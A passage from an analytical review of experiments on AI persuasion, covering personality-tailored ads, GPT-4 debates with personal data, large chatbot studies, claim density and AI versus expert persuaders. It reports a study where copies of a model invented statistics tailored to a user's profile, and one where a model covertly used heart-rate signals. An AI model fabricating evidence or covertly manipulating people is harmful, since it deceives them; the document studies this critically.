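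Next, the researchers had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite ads in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it, and chose the ten pairs that differed most. With GPT-3's ads, the effect of distance shrank to 0.01 points and narrowly missed statistical significance. With ChatGPT's ads, it was 0.03 points, which was significant but less than half the effect for human-written ads.

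*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of traits and topics. (Sandra Matz also led the 2017 Facebook campaigns.) Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants, GPT-3 and ChatGPT wrote ads for phones, sneakers and a trip to Rome, messages about exercise, and speeches on climate change. Of the 33 effects of matching messages to readers' traits, 30 were in the predicted direction and 20 were statistically significant. Matching worked fairly consistently for openness and extraversion and never worked for agreeableness.

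In the political part of the study, ChatGPT wrote five speeches in favour of climate action, each appealing to a different moral concern. Participants divided 100 points among the speeches according to how persuasive they found them. People who cared more about fairness gave more points to the fairness speech, and the same held for loyalty and authority, but not for purity or care.

Asking people to compare speeches and choose between them can exaggerate the importance of matching a speech to its reader. In a stricter sub-study, each of 320 people read only one climate speech, based on either fairness or loyalty. Participants still rated a speech higher when it suited their political ideology, but matching had no detectable effect on how much money they said they would donate to the politician.

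### From a rating to a persuaded voter

Simchon and colleagues acknowledged that their effects were small but argued that they add up when a campaign reaches many people. They simulated 100,000 responses and calculated that replacing an average mismatch with a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people, and that going from the worst match to the best would persuade 11,405 more. These numbers seem alarming because fractions of a percentage point decide many elections.

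The simulation counts people as persuaded if they rate the ad above 3, the midpoint of the scale. Many ratings are close to 3, so a tiny shift can move many people above it. As a rough check, suppose ratings follow a bell curve with an average of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 1.26, about what Carrella and colleagues found with similar ads. Then 40.6% of ratings are above 3. If everyone's rating rises by only 0.08 points, the share becomes 43.1%, an increase of about 2,480 people in every 100,000, which is almost exactly the published figure.

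The second study of human-written ads also implies a rise of 0.08 points for a reader who starts one standard deviation away from the ad. The same calculation gives about 930 people when it uses the 0.03 points for ChatGPT's ads. The published projection therefore probably describes ads by human writers more than the automated "manipulation machine" that Simchon's team was warning about.

Even the smaller number depends on generous assumptions. The campaign must know each person's openness exactly, everybody must read the ad, and the alternative must be an ad with an average mismatch rather than a good generic one. Above all, a high rating must mean that the ad changed the reader's mind. A committed Green voter may rate a Green Party ad as very persuasive, and a well-matched one even higher, without the party gaining a vote.

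Psychologists disagree about how well such ratings indicate actual persuasion. Simchon and colleagues cited a review of earlier studies that found a correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of messages and their attitudes or intentions. Critics reply, as Carrella and colleagues explain, that a correlation across people does not show which message works better. Easily impressed readers might rate every ad highly and also change their opinions more, which would produce a correlation even if the highest-rated ad changed no more minds than the lowest-rated one.

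Carrella's team defended ratings by citing a study of anti-vaping ads, in which the ads that people found more persuasive left them less susceptible to vaping much later. They also noted that their own scale asked whether people liked the ad and would click on its link. Those answers are useful to advertisers, but they don't measure agreement with the ad's argument.

In experiments on AI-written messages, tailoring changed how people judged a message without measurably making it more persuasive. When Hackenburg and Margetts asked what sort of person would find the message compelling, readers of correctly tailored messages were 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to say someone somewhat similar to themselves. They had noticed the tailoring slightly, but their opinions moved no further than those of readers of generic messages. In the stricter sub-study by Matz and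 colleagues, matching an iPhone ad to the reader raised its ratings but not the price people said they would pay for the phone. These results are a good reason to treat higher ratings as evidence that people like a tailored message, and to call it more persuasive only if measured opinions show that it is.

### What the tailored message has to beat

As with the 2017 Facebook ads, comparing matched messages with mismatched ones can exaggerate the gain from tailoring. On NATO, GPT-4's correctly tailored messages moved people 4.66 points further than its falsely tailored ones, a highly significant difference, but they did worse than its generic ones. Comparing only the two tailored versions would have led to the opposite conclusion, that tailoring helped.

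Neither of the AI experiments by Simchon and colleagues included a generic ad, since each ad came in one version for open-minded people and one for conventional people. Most of the sub-studies by Matz and colleagues also lacked a generic ad. Matz's team acknowledged that it could not tell how much good matches had helped and how much bad matches had hurt.

Their final sub-study did include generic ads. ChatGPT wrote each of 297 people an ad for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers, both tailored to the person's most pronounced personality trait. People who first saw the tailored Rome ad rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than others rated a generic ad, and were willing to pay $117 more for the trip. For the sneakers, neither difference was significant. The researchers suggested that there is more to personalize in an ad for a holiday than in one for shoes.

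The comparison was fair because both prompts simply asked for a short ad. But a campaign would want to know whether tailoring beats the best generic message it can get. Hackenburg and Margetts made the test harder for tailoring by telling GPT-4 to choose the arguments, tone and style that would make its generic messages most persuasive.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, describes a study by El Baff and colleagues in which language models rewrote ineffective political arguments to appeal to liberals or conservatives. People rated the new versions as more effective than the originals. This comparison is also weak, because it can't separate the benefit of tailoring from the benefit of ordinary editing.

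A more recent advertising study, *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), tested one-line ads that GPT-3.5 wrote for an invented phone. One ad was for people high in openness, and the other was for people high in neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel overwhelmed. Readers high in openness rated their ad 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 among other readers, and said they were more likely to buy the phone. Readers high in neuroticism liked their ad slightly less than other readers did, though that difference could be chance. An ad that plays on people's anxieties may make them more cautious about buying.

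The two ratings of the openness ad came from different people, so they may differ only because open-minded people are keener on new phones. In a second experiment, Meguellati and colleagues used newer models and general appeals, such as expert endorsements, without any personal data. In that experiment, 59.1% of participants preferred the AI-made ad to a human-made one, whereas AI and human writers had been about level in the first. The two experiments used different models, kinds of ad and measures, so comparing them doesn't establish that AI is better at general appeals than at personal ones.

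### Was the null result to be expected?

Matz and Teeny wrote a letter in response to the GPT-4 experiment, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered it in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. According to the reply, Matz and Teeny cautioned against treating the result as conclusive. They objected mainly that GPT-4 had not personalized its messages enough and that it had worked from "simple sociodemographics" instead of "rich psychological characteristics". They argued that a null result was to be expected with such data.

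Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that readers had seen only slight signs of personalization. They also denied concluding that personalization can't work, since their article had said that better models or methods might succeed. But they called the argument about data puzzling. Decades of research show that party, race, age and gender shape political attitudes and responses to messages, and campaigns have this information but rarely have personality scores.

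Other evidence also indicates that simple facts about voters can be useful, so the null result was not inevitable. Tappin and colleagues improved their results considerably by choosing ads based on a single attribute, such as party. In the climate study by Matz and colleagues, political ideology predicted which speeches people preferred, and ideology was one of the ten attributes available to GPT-4.

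GPT-4 may not have been able to use those facts effectively. The algorithm in Tappin's experiment had learned from thousands of people's answers which ads worked on whom, whereas GPT-4 had to infer this from a short description. A richer description might not have solved the problem. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a full personality profile, it wrote one sentence for each trait in turn, so they used one trait per person instead. If GPT-4 handled nine attributes the same way, that would help explain why nine worked no better than one.

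Noels and colleagues think researchers should ask which method uses personal data best and how much it gains, rather than whether personalization can help, because a persuader with personal data has more options than one without. They suspect that the null results come from poor methods. But as with finished ads, the extra options are certain to be harmless only if the persuader knows what works on whom. A persuader who has to guess can end up worse off, as GPT-4 did on China and NATO. The suspicion about methods is also hard to disprove, since a believer in personalization can blame any null result on the method used.

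Teeny is optimistic about what AI could do with enough data. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion*, he compares AI to a salesperson who knows everything about a customer and speaks of "the industrialization of influence". To test that idea in politics, researchers would have to give a model rich psychological data, compare its messages with strong generic ones, and measure people's opinions before and after. Neither side of this exchange had run such a test. They had also used models no newer than GPT-4, which is far less capable than today's systems.

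### Telling readers about the targeting

Transparency is a popular remedy for microtargeting, and the European Union's AI Act relies on it heavily. Carrella and colleagues tested a simple version, popups telling readers that an ad appeared to be written in a style tailored to appeal to them. In the last two of their three studies, the popups added that this was probably the result of psychological microtargeting. The ads were real Facebook ads from the collection Simchon's team had used, so AI did not write them. Across the three studies, 1,767 people each saw five ads that suited their level of openness, shown without a popup, five more that did, shown with one, and five that suited them less well.

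Well-matched ads scored 0.15 to 0.22 points higher than poorly matched ones on the five-point scale. The popup warning reduced this advantage by 0.03 to 0.06 points, so most of it remained. Participants may not have minded the targeting, because they knew it used their own survey answers rather than data collected without their knowledge. Some may even have taken the warning as a sign that the ad would suit them.

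Matz and colleagues got a similar result with AI-written iPhone ads. They told some participants that AI had written the ads and others that AI had also tailored them to different personalities. Neither disclosure detectably changed the effect of matching ads to personality, but each group had only about 160 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate reduction in that effect.

These studies tested whether a warning makes people rate a tailored ad lower, but not whether it keeps the ad from changing their opinions. If tailoring barely changes opinions, there is little for a warning to prevent. Carrella and colleagues suggest that popups might still make people less likely to click on or share a targeted ad, but they did not measure this.

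## Personal data in live conversation with AI

Unlike a written message, a chatbot can ask people questions and answer their objections. Personal data might help more in conversation, because the model has several turns to use it, or less, because people soon tell the model much of what a profile contains. The best-known figure in favour of personal data comes from a small experiment on debates, and a much larger set of experiments found a real but small gain.

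### Debates with GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports an experiment in which 900 Americans held 600 ten-minute debates on 30 propositions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The researchers randomly assigned each person a side and an opponent, either GPT-4 or another participant. In half the debates, the opponent received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

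The table compares three kinds of opponent with a human who had no personal data. The second column shows the change in the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval | Chance of being the more persuasive, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | 64% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 55% |
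| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 46% |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an 81.2% rise in the odds is a smaller rise in the chance. If 30% of people end up agreeing with a human opponent, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 0.78, or a chance of 44%.

The researchers reported that when GPT-4 with personal data and a human without it were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. This figure is 1.812 divided by 2.812, and the last column of the table shows the results of the same calculation for the other opponents.

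None of these rows compares GPT-4 with and without the data. Salvi and colleagues corrected the P-value for that comparison from 0.04 to 0.07. The data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. At those odds, GPT-4 with the data would beat GPT-4 without it about 60% of the time, with a plausible range of 49% to 69%. The 150 debates of each kind were far too few to settle the question.

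In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) misread the 81.2% figure as the gain from personal data, as Dalmiere and colleagues did. They also treated a change in odds as a change in persuasiveness.

In the debates, every participant had to argue for an assigned side, and people who argue for a position may persuade themselves of it. On average, participants moved towards their own assigned side in every condition except the one in which GPT-4 had personal data. No group skipped the debate, so the experiment can't separate the opponent's influence from this self-persuasion.

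It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the data. The texts it wrote with personal data were very similar in tone, vocabulary and readability to those it wrote without. The researchers suspected that the data changed which issues GPT-4 raised, but they had not established this.

### Three ways of using a profile

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were large enough to detect a much smaller gain. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 political issues. The three studies had 76,977 participants in total, but some people took part in more than one, so there were 42,357 different people. Participants in the first study each had two conversations, so the analysis of personal data covers more than 91,000 conversations.

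Before the conversation, each person rated their agreement and wrote a few words explaining their view. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly assigned whether the model received personal data, and they tried three ways of using it.

The simplest method was to add the data to the prompt. In the first study, the model received the person's initial rating and written explanation before it began to argue. A campaign might know more about someone's life, but this information is unusually relevant because it includes the person's own reasons for disagreeing.

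In the second study, the researchers also used supervised fine-tuning, training the model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study. Roughly half of these conversations came with a profile. Besides the rating and explanation, the profile covered age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in one's view and the importance of the issue. In principle, the model could learn from these examples how a successful persuader responds to different kinds of people.

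The remaining method used a reward model, a separate model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. In the second and third studies, the reward model saw the person's full profile in about half the conversations. This method comes closest to the targeting algorithm of Tappin and colleagues, since the reward model had learned from more than 56,000 earlier conversations what changed people's minds.

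### A gain of less than half a point

Across all methods and studies, personal data added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). Conversations without personal data moved people by 8.5 points, so the data made conversations about 5% more persuasive. The gain is very unlikely to be due to chance alone, but even at the top of the interval, the improvement would be less than 8%.

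The average combines 11 comparisons, whose estimated gains range from −0.20 to +0.94 points. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore wrote that the gain never exceeds 1 point. That is true of the estimates, but seven of the 11 confidence intervals extend above 1, so one particular method could still produce a larger gain. However, the estimates vary about as much as they would by chance alone if the true gain were 0.43 points in every comparison.

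Averaging subsets of the comparisons in the same way gives a rough idea of whether better methods increase the gain from personalization. The gain was 0.67 points where a reward model chose the replies and 0.36 where none did. It was 0.48 points for chat models trained by companies such as OpenAI and 0.35 for open models that the researchers had trained for conversation themselves. The gain was larger with the better methods in both cases, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

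Judging by how much people's answers varied in these studies, an experiment would need roughly 43,000 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points. The debate experiment had 300 for its comparison of GPT-4 with and without personal data. A gain of 0.43 points would very roughly correspond to a 5% rise in the odds in that experiment, which is well inside its interval, so the two sets of results are compatible.

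Their best estimates are still far apart, since a 48.7% rise in the odds would correspond to about 3.5 points on the 0–100 scale. The difference may be due to chance, or to the format. The debate prompt limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage. A persuader with so little space has to pick the right argument immediately, and a profile may help it choose. In a longer conversation, a model can try several arguments and see which ones work.

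The 0.43-point gain is also compatible with the null result for GPT-4's written messages, because that experiment could not rule out gains of up to about 0.9 points.

### How personal data rank among other improvements

The same experiments measured several other ways of making AI more persuasive. Most of them helped more than personal data did.

| Change | Added effect in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of its 200-word message | 3.60 |
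| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of its 200-word message | 2.94 |
| A reward model choosing replies, open models | 2.32 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computation in initial training | 1.59 |
| A reward model choosing replies, companies' models | 0.63 |
| Personal data | 0.43 |
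| Supervised fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open models | 0.26 |

The last gain in the table could be due to chance. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, and Hackenburg and colleagues attributed the difference between them to post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable chatbot. OpenAI's update increased persuasion about eight times as much as personal data did. The prompt to use facts and evidence increased it about five times as much as personal data did, apparently because it led models to make more factual claims.

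The reward model was especially effective with small models. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download, from 5.9 to 9.0 points, slightly above that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A persuader with few resources could therefore gain much more by selecting better replies than by buying profiles, provided it had enough past conversations to train the reward model.

The order in the table partly depends on the size of the changes the researchers tested. The tenfold increase in computation was arbitrary. For the companies' own models, its estimated benefit was only 0.32 points, with an interval that included zero and extended past one point. Grok-3, probably the largest model in the experiments, was less persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o (9.1 points against 11.8). So a campaign choosing among commercial chatbots may gain no more from a bigger model than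 from personal data.

A campaign that already has a voter database can add personal data to a prompt at almost no cost, so even a small gain may be worthwhile. But prompting the model to emphasize evidence costs no more and works much better.

To estimate how persuasive these improvements could be when combined, the researchers used machine learning to pick out the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, given their model, prompt, training and use of personal data. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Personal data can account for only a small part of that 6.5-point difference.

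### The lead of conversation over text after a month

The largest gain in the table comes from holding a conversation instead of sending a message. Hackenburg and colleagues noted that this contrasts sharply with smaller studies, including Argyle and colleagues' experiments. But the advantage did not last in the one study that followed people up. The table shows GPT-4o's effects, in points, immediately afterwards and one month later.

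| Format | Immediately | After one month | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, first round | 8.80 | 3.17 | 36% |
| 200-word message, first round | 6.05 | 3.00 | 50% |
| Conversation, second round | 8.99 | 3.75 | 42% |

The first two rows are comparable because both groups considered the same ten issues. The conversation's lead shrank from 2.75 points to 0.17, a statistically significant drop. The later estimates are imprecise, so a lasting lead of a point or more is possible. Still, a campaign that contacts people a month before a vote can't assume that a nine-minute conversation will leave them more persuaded than a page of text would.

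All published estimates of the gain from personal data come from questions asked right after the conversation. If that gain fades as quickly as the rest of the effect, less than 0.2 points would remain after a month. It could fade more slowly if arguments that suit someone's circumstances are easier to remember, but there is no evidence either way from the experiments.

### What a model learns by listening

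The 0.43 points measure only the value of having data before the conversation starts, because a model without a profile also reads every reply and can adapt its argument to the person.

Suppose a model is arguing for higher fuel taxes. One version has a profile that identifies the other person as a home carer, and it begins by proposing an exemption for people who drive for work. The other version starts with air pollution. The person objects that she drives to six clients a day, and the model then proposes the same exemption. The profile saved one turn. What the experiments measured is

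gain from prior data = effect with profile and listening − effect with listening alone

Both terms include whatever the model gains from listening, so subtracting one from the other removes most of it.

This makes the small gain hard to interpret. Hackenburg and colleagues saw it as support for theories that people differ little in how they respond to political messages. But the gain would also be small if people differed a lot and the model quickly inferred those differences from what they said. In that case, adapting to each person would be powerful, and only the data collected beforehand would be unimportant.

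A conversation lets a model adapt, but it also takes longer than a written message, contains more arguments and keeps the person involved. Conversation's advantages of 2.94 and 3.60 points over a written message combine the effects of all these differences, and nobody has separated them in these data.

An experiment could give some people a live conversation and show others the model's side of somebody else's conversation on the same issue. Both groups would see the same amount of argument, but only the first would see arguments that responded to them. Another experiment could add profiles to both written messages and conversations. If responding to what people say makes profiles redundant, profiles should help more in the written messages. Hackenburg and colleagues varied personal data only in conversations.

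The different persuasion strategies provide some indirect evidence. In each conversation, the researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions, two of which relied on understanding the other person. Deep canvassing, a technique from doorstep campaigning, starts by drawing out a person's views and experiences. Moral reframing ties a policy to the person's own moral values. Both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible, deep canvassing by 1.53 points and moral reframing by 0.78.

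These results show that spending a short conversation on understanding someone can be a poor use of the time. But both strategies also led models to make few factual claims, so the results don't show that adapting to the person is useless. The techniques may still work when humans use them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that people may find empathy less convincing from a machine.

An instruction that described all the strategies and let the model choose among them did 1.37 points better than the basic prompt. Having that choice may have helped the model adapt to each person, but telling every model to concentrate on evidence was still more effective.

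### Heart rate and pupil size

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested whether a model could persuade people by using signals such as heart rate and pupil size. People have little control over these signals, whereas they can choose what to tell a chatbot. The signals also change from moment to moment, unlike the lasting differences between people that a profile describes, so they could, in theory, show how someone is reacting to an argument.

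The researchers recruited 24 people through their university and had each hold four spoken conversations in a virtual-reality headset. GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions the participants had chosen themselves. In two of the conversations, the model received measurements of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn, along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. The headset looked and felt the same throughout, and participants learned about the sensing only after their second conversation.

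People moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale when sensing was on than when it was off (interval 0.06 to 1.07). They moved at least one point towards it in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing on, compared with 12 of 46 with sensing off. While the sensing was still secret, they also rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive when sensing was on.

These effects are surprisingly large. A gain of 0.57 points is equivalent to about 9.5 points on a 0–100 scale, which is more than the average effect of a conversation without personal data in the 2025 experiments. When small experiments find an effect, they often overestimate it, and this interval is consistent with a gain of only 1 point on the 0–100 scale.

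The comparison also changed two things at once, because turning sensing off removed both the signals and the instruction to infer and adapt. In a preliminary test, Wei and colleagues asked four judges to look for emotional adaptation in the model's replies. The judges saw it in nearly all replies when the model had both the signals and the instruction, in 15% when it had only the instruction, and in 3% when it had only the signals. The combination clearly changed what the model wrote, but the test does not show that the model inferred people's emotions correctly.

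To show that, the researchers would have needed to give the model false signals, such as another person's heart rate. The 2024 experiment on written messages included a similar check by tailoring some messages to the wrong attributes. Without such a check, a simpler explanation is possible, which is that the instructions made the model more assertive and people found this more convincing regardless of their own physical signals. With sensing on, 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off.

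After the researchers revealed the sensing, people rated the chatbot as less persuasive, and the boost that sensing gave those ratings shrank to 0.33 points, which was not statistically significant. How far their opinions moved did not clearly change. But the researchers always revealed the sensing halfway through the session, so tiredness or practice could also explain the lower ratings.

### Personal data combined with invented statistics

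A persuader who is willing to misuse personal data may also be willing to lie. Timm and colleagues tested the use of personal data and lying together in 198 trials with 33 people, using GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model. Each person debated the model four times and read two short arguments, one by a human and one by the model. Unlike in the GPT-4 debates, people defended the side they already favoured.

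In the combined version, three copies of the model prepared each reply in a private discussion. The first studied the person's age, gender, profession, education, country and personality scores and suggested an approach. The second supplied statistics, which it was allowed to make up. The third wrote the reply. In one debate about social media moderation, the first copy pointed out that the user was a teacher who probably worried about censorship. The second offered a survey by a "Digital Safety Institute" in which 62% of users said moderation made discussion healthier. The third then wrote a reply assuring her that moderation did not silence dissent and citing the 62% figure.

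This version had a 51% chance of moving people towards the model's side, compared with 32% for the human-written argument. The difference can't be attributed to personal data, because the two conditions also differed in who wrote the argument, whether there was a debate, whether the statistics could be false, and how many copies of the model worked on the reply.

The experiment included debates that used only personal data and debates that used no special strategy, which is the right comparison for measuring the gain from personalization. But with 33 people, the margin of error on the difference between two such percentages is more than 20 percentage points, so the experiment could detect only a very large benefit.

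The example also suggests that personalization and fabrication might reinforce each other. A profile can identify the worry that keeps someone from being persuaded, and a model that fabricates evidence can always produce a statistic to address it, even when an honest persuader would have no suitable evidence. Testing this idea would require thousands of participants instead of dozens, and four versions of the debate: with a profile, with permission to fabricate, with both, and with neither.

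### Repeated conversations, memory and intimate data

Nearly all these conversations were one-off exchanges between strangers. Many people now talk to the same chatbot every day, and it may remember their work, health and family problems. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) took a step towards studying longer relationships by publishing 3,080 conversations from 770 Italians, each of whom discussed climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation with the same model once a week for four weeks.

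After each ten-turn conversation, participants reported how far it had changed their opinion and how firmly they held their original view. They also said how they would divide an imaginary 100 euros between themselves and a relevant charity. The researchers had measured participants' personality and trust in language models, so others can use the data to study who reports changing their mind and whether such reports become more or less common over the weeks.

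The study can't show how much the conversations persuaded anyone. It had no control group, and it did not vary whether the model had personal data or remembered earlier sessions. The models were not assigned a position to argue for, but were told to point out fallacies in the user's arguments and stay on the subject. Only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered provided complete, usable records. Those who stayed for a month of weekly debates with an AI are probably more interested in such conversations than most people.

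The only good experimental evidence on repeated contact is Kalla's field experiment with quiet persuasion. It provides little evidence about a chatbot that openly returns to an issue week after week and builds on what the person said last time.

The effect of using intimate data also remains untested. The richest profile in the 2025 experiments contained a person's stated view, their reasons and nine survey answers, but no private messages, medical worries, purchases or years of conversations with a chatbot. Such records might reveal things that people would never mention in a nine-minute discussion with a stranger, and that an AI therefore could not learn by listening. They might also contain a great deal that is irrelevant to a person's view of, say, immigration policy.

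Researchers could fairly easily use existing chatbots to test whether a long shared history with a user increases persuasion by more than 0.43 points. They could recruit long-time users of the same chatbot, randomly turn its memory on for some and off for others, have it argue for a policy, and measure opinions before and after the conversation. The Algorithms+Elections Project also turned memory on and off before the 2026 midterms to compare chatbots' answers to election questions.

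## The quantity of information in a single conversation

Besides holding more conversations, a persuader can put more information into each one. This does not reach more people, but it may make each conversation more persuasive.

Researchers measure how much information a conversation contains by claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims the persuader makes in it. A claim is fact-checkable if evidence could settle whether it is true, so "Rents in Leeds rose by 9% last year" counts even if it is false, but "Everyone deserves a decent home" does not.

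### Counting and checking claims

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o extract every fact-checkable claim from the chatbots' messages, one message at a time. It found 466,769 claims in 668,823 messages, or 0.70 per message. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims rated above 50 as accurate.

To test this method, two professional fact-checkers did the same work by hand on 198 messages. Their claim counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, and their accuracy ratings at 0.84. The researchers chose the messages to range from no claims to ten. This wide range makes high correlations easier to get, so the correlations may be lower for ordinary messages, most of which contain one claim or none.

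Newer models seem to make more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment that used the same persuasion prompt as a 2025 study and 60 of the same political stances. The chatbot made 2.01 claims per message, nearly three times as many as in 2025. The newer model is the most likely reason, but nobody compared the two models under identical conditions.

### What one more claim is worth

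The average conversation in 2025 contained 5.6 claims, but the number depended heavily on the model's instructions. The researchers compared the average number of claims under each of the eight randomly assigned prompts with people's average agreement afterwards. Prompts that produced more claims also persuaded people more, by 0.30 points per additional claim (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). At that rate, the 0.43-point gain from personal data is equivalent to about one and a half additional claims.

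Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how well claim density could explain differences in people's opinions between all their experimental conditions, each a particular combination of model, prompt, extra training and use of personal data. They predicted the average number of claims in each condition, used that number to predict people's opinions after the conversation, and compared the result with the best prediction they could make from the conditions themselves. Claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation, and for 75% among models that companies had trained for conversation. These percentages apply to differences between conditions, not to the much larger differences between individual people.

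The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that information density "drives persuasion" more than personalization does. That wording is stronger than the evidence supports, because the researchers randomized the prompts, not the claims, and a prompt that asks for facts may also change a conversation's tone and structure.

Claim density also explains some of the 2025 results much better than others. The 500 conversations that the researchers predicted to be most persuasive contained 22.5 claims, or 16.9 more than average. At 0.30 points each, the extra claims would account for about 5.1 of these conversations' 6.5-point advantage over the average. The reward model that selected replies produced a 2.32-point gain for open models with only 1.15 extra claims, which would account for about 0.35 points. Most of its benefit probably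 came from something else, such as better-chosen claims.

### AI against expert persuaders

If claim density matters this much, human persuaders should be at a disadvantage in written conversations, because they can't type as fast as a model. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The human persuaders were ordinary members of the public, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

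The debaters researched their issues in advance, held about five practice conversations each and competed for bonuses of £1,000. AI still beat them by 6.0 points in the first study. The canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, trailed AI by 5.9 points.

The human persuaders didn't have to rely on facts, and in 71% of their conversations they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening. AI was 6.0 points more persuasive than humans were in these conversations, which were no more persuasive than the ones in which humans relied mainly on facts.

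In a second study, the debaters received a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past conversations and see what the AI would have said at key moments. After this coaching, they were still 4.1 points behind.

### Holding AI to human speed

The researchers then tried slowing the AI down and shortening its messages. It normally answered in less than a second with about 294 words, whereas the uncoached debaters had taken 95 seconds to send 54. In the constrained version, the software delayed each reply by about 92 seconds, and the prompt set a target length meant to average 51 words per message.

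Models are poor at keeping to a word count, so the researchers reset each model's target every day:

new target = (debaters' average − share of sample collected × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − share of sample collected)

Suppose a model has averaged 60 words in the first 40% of its conversations. To bring its final average back to 51, its new target for the remaining 60% is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words. In practice, the constrained models averaged 55 words.

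The constraint reduced the number of claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. It also made AI 4.2 points less persuasive, which left it as persuasive as the coached debaters.

This is the best evidence that AI's advantage comes from how much it can write in a short time. People were randomly assigned to each version, so the constraint must have caused the loss. But the constraint changed message length, speed and the number of claims all at once, so the missing claims may not be the whole explanation. Someone who waits a minute and a half for every reply may lose interest, and a model may argue badly in 50 words. Long, rapid messages may also leave people less time to think of objections.

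People's ratings suggest that information was a large part of the effect. Under the constraint, their ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points out of 100. But their ratings of how well understood they felt also fell by 6.8 points, and their enjoyment of the conversation fell by 6.4.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI no longer had a detectable advantage over humans. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. These are correlations, and a proper test would vary the number of claims, the length of messages and the delay independently. For example, some people would get long messages with few claims, and others would get short messages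 with many.

The 89% comes from a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling of claims adds the same amount of persuasion. If the missing claims explain the whole 4.2-point loss, each doubling adds about 2.6 points. One more claim then adds about 0.3 points to a conversation that already has 12, in line with the 2025 estimate, but only 0.1 points to one that has 37. By this estimate, AI persuaders that already make dozens of claims would gain little from making more.

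### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible explanations for why more claims might persuade people more, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may push opinion a little further. A larger set of claims may be more likely to include one that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing them.

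If making more claims persuades people by raising the chance of including the right argument, this could explain why personal data add so little. Suppose each claim has an independent 5% chance of persuading the listener. The chance that at least one succeeds is 46% with 12 claims (1 − 0.95¹²) and 85% with 37, so using a profile to choose the best claim would add little when a model makes 37. Personal data should then help most when the persuader can make only a few claims. Researchers could test this by giving profiles both to models limited to a few claims and to models without that limit.

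An experiment on conspiracy theories suggests that the relevance of evidence can matter more than its quantity. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they found it compelling. GPT-4 then argued against it, and belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the model to be as brief as possible, it wrote about half as many words and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2. Belief fell by 13.8 points, which was not significantly different from the 10.9-point drop. When they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

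The brief version mostly cut friendly remarks and kept the evidence, so it was a milder test of claim density than the constraint on AI in the contest with experts. By the logarithmic rule above, losing a third of the claims should reduce the effect by about 1.5 points, which is just about within the uncertainty of the brief version's result, so the two experiments don't clearly conflict. They also concern different kinds of opinion. Evidence may do less to settle whether taxes should rise than whether the moon landing was faked, which is a question of fact.

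### Accurate and inaccurate claims

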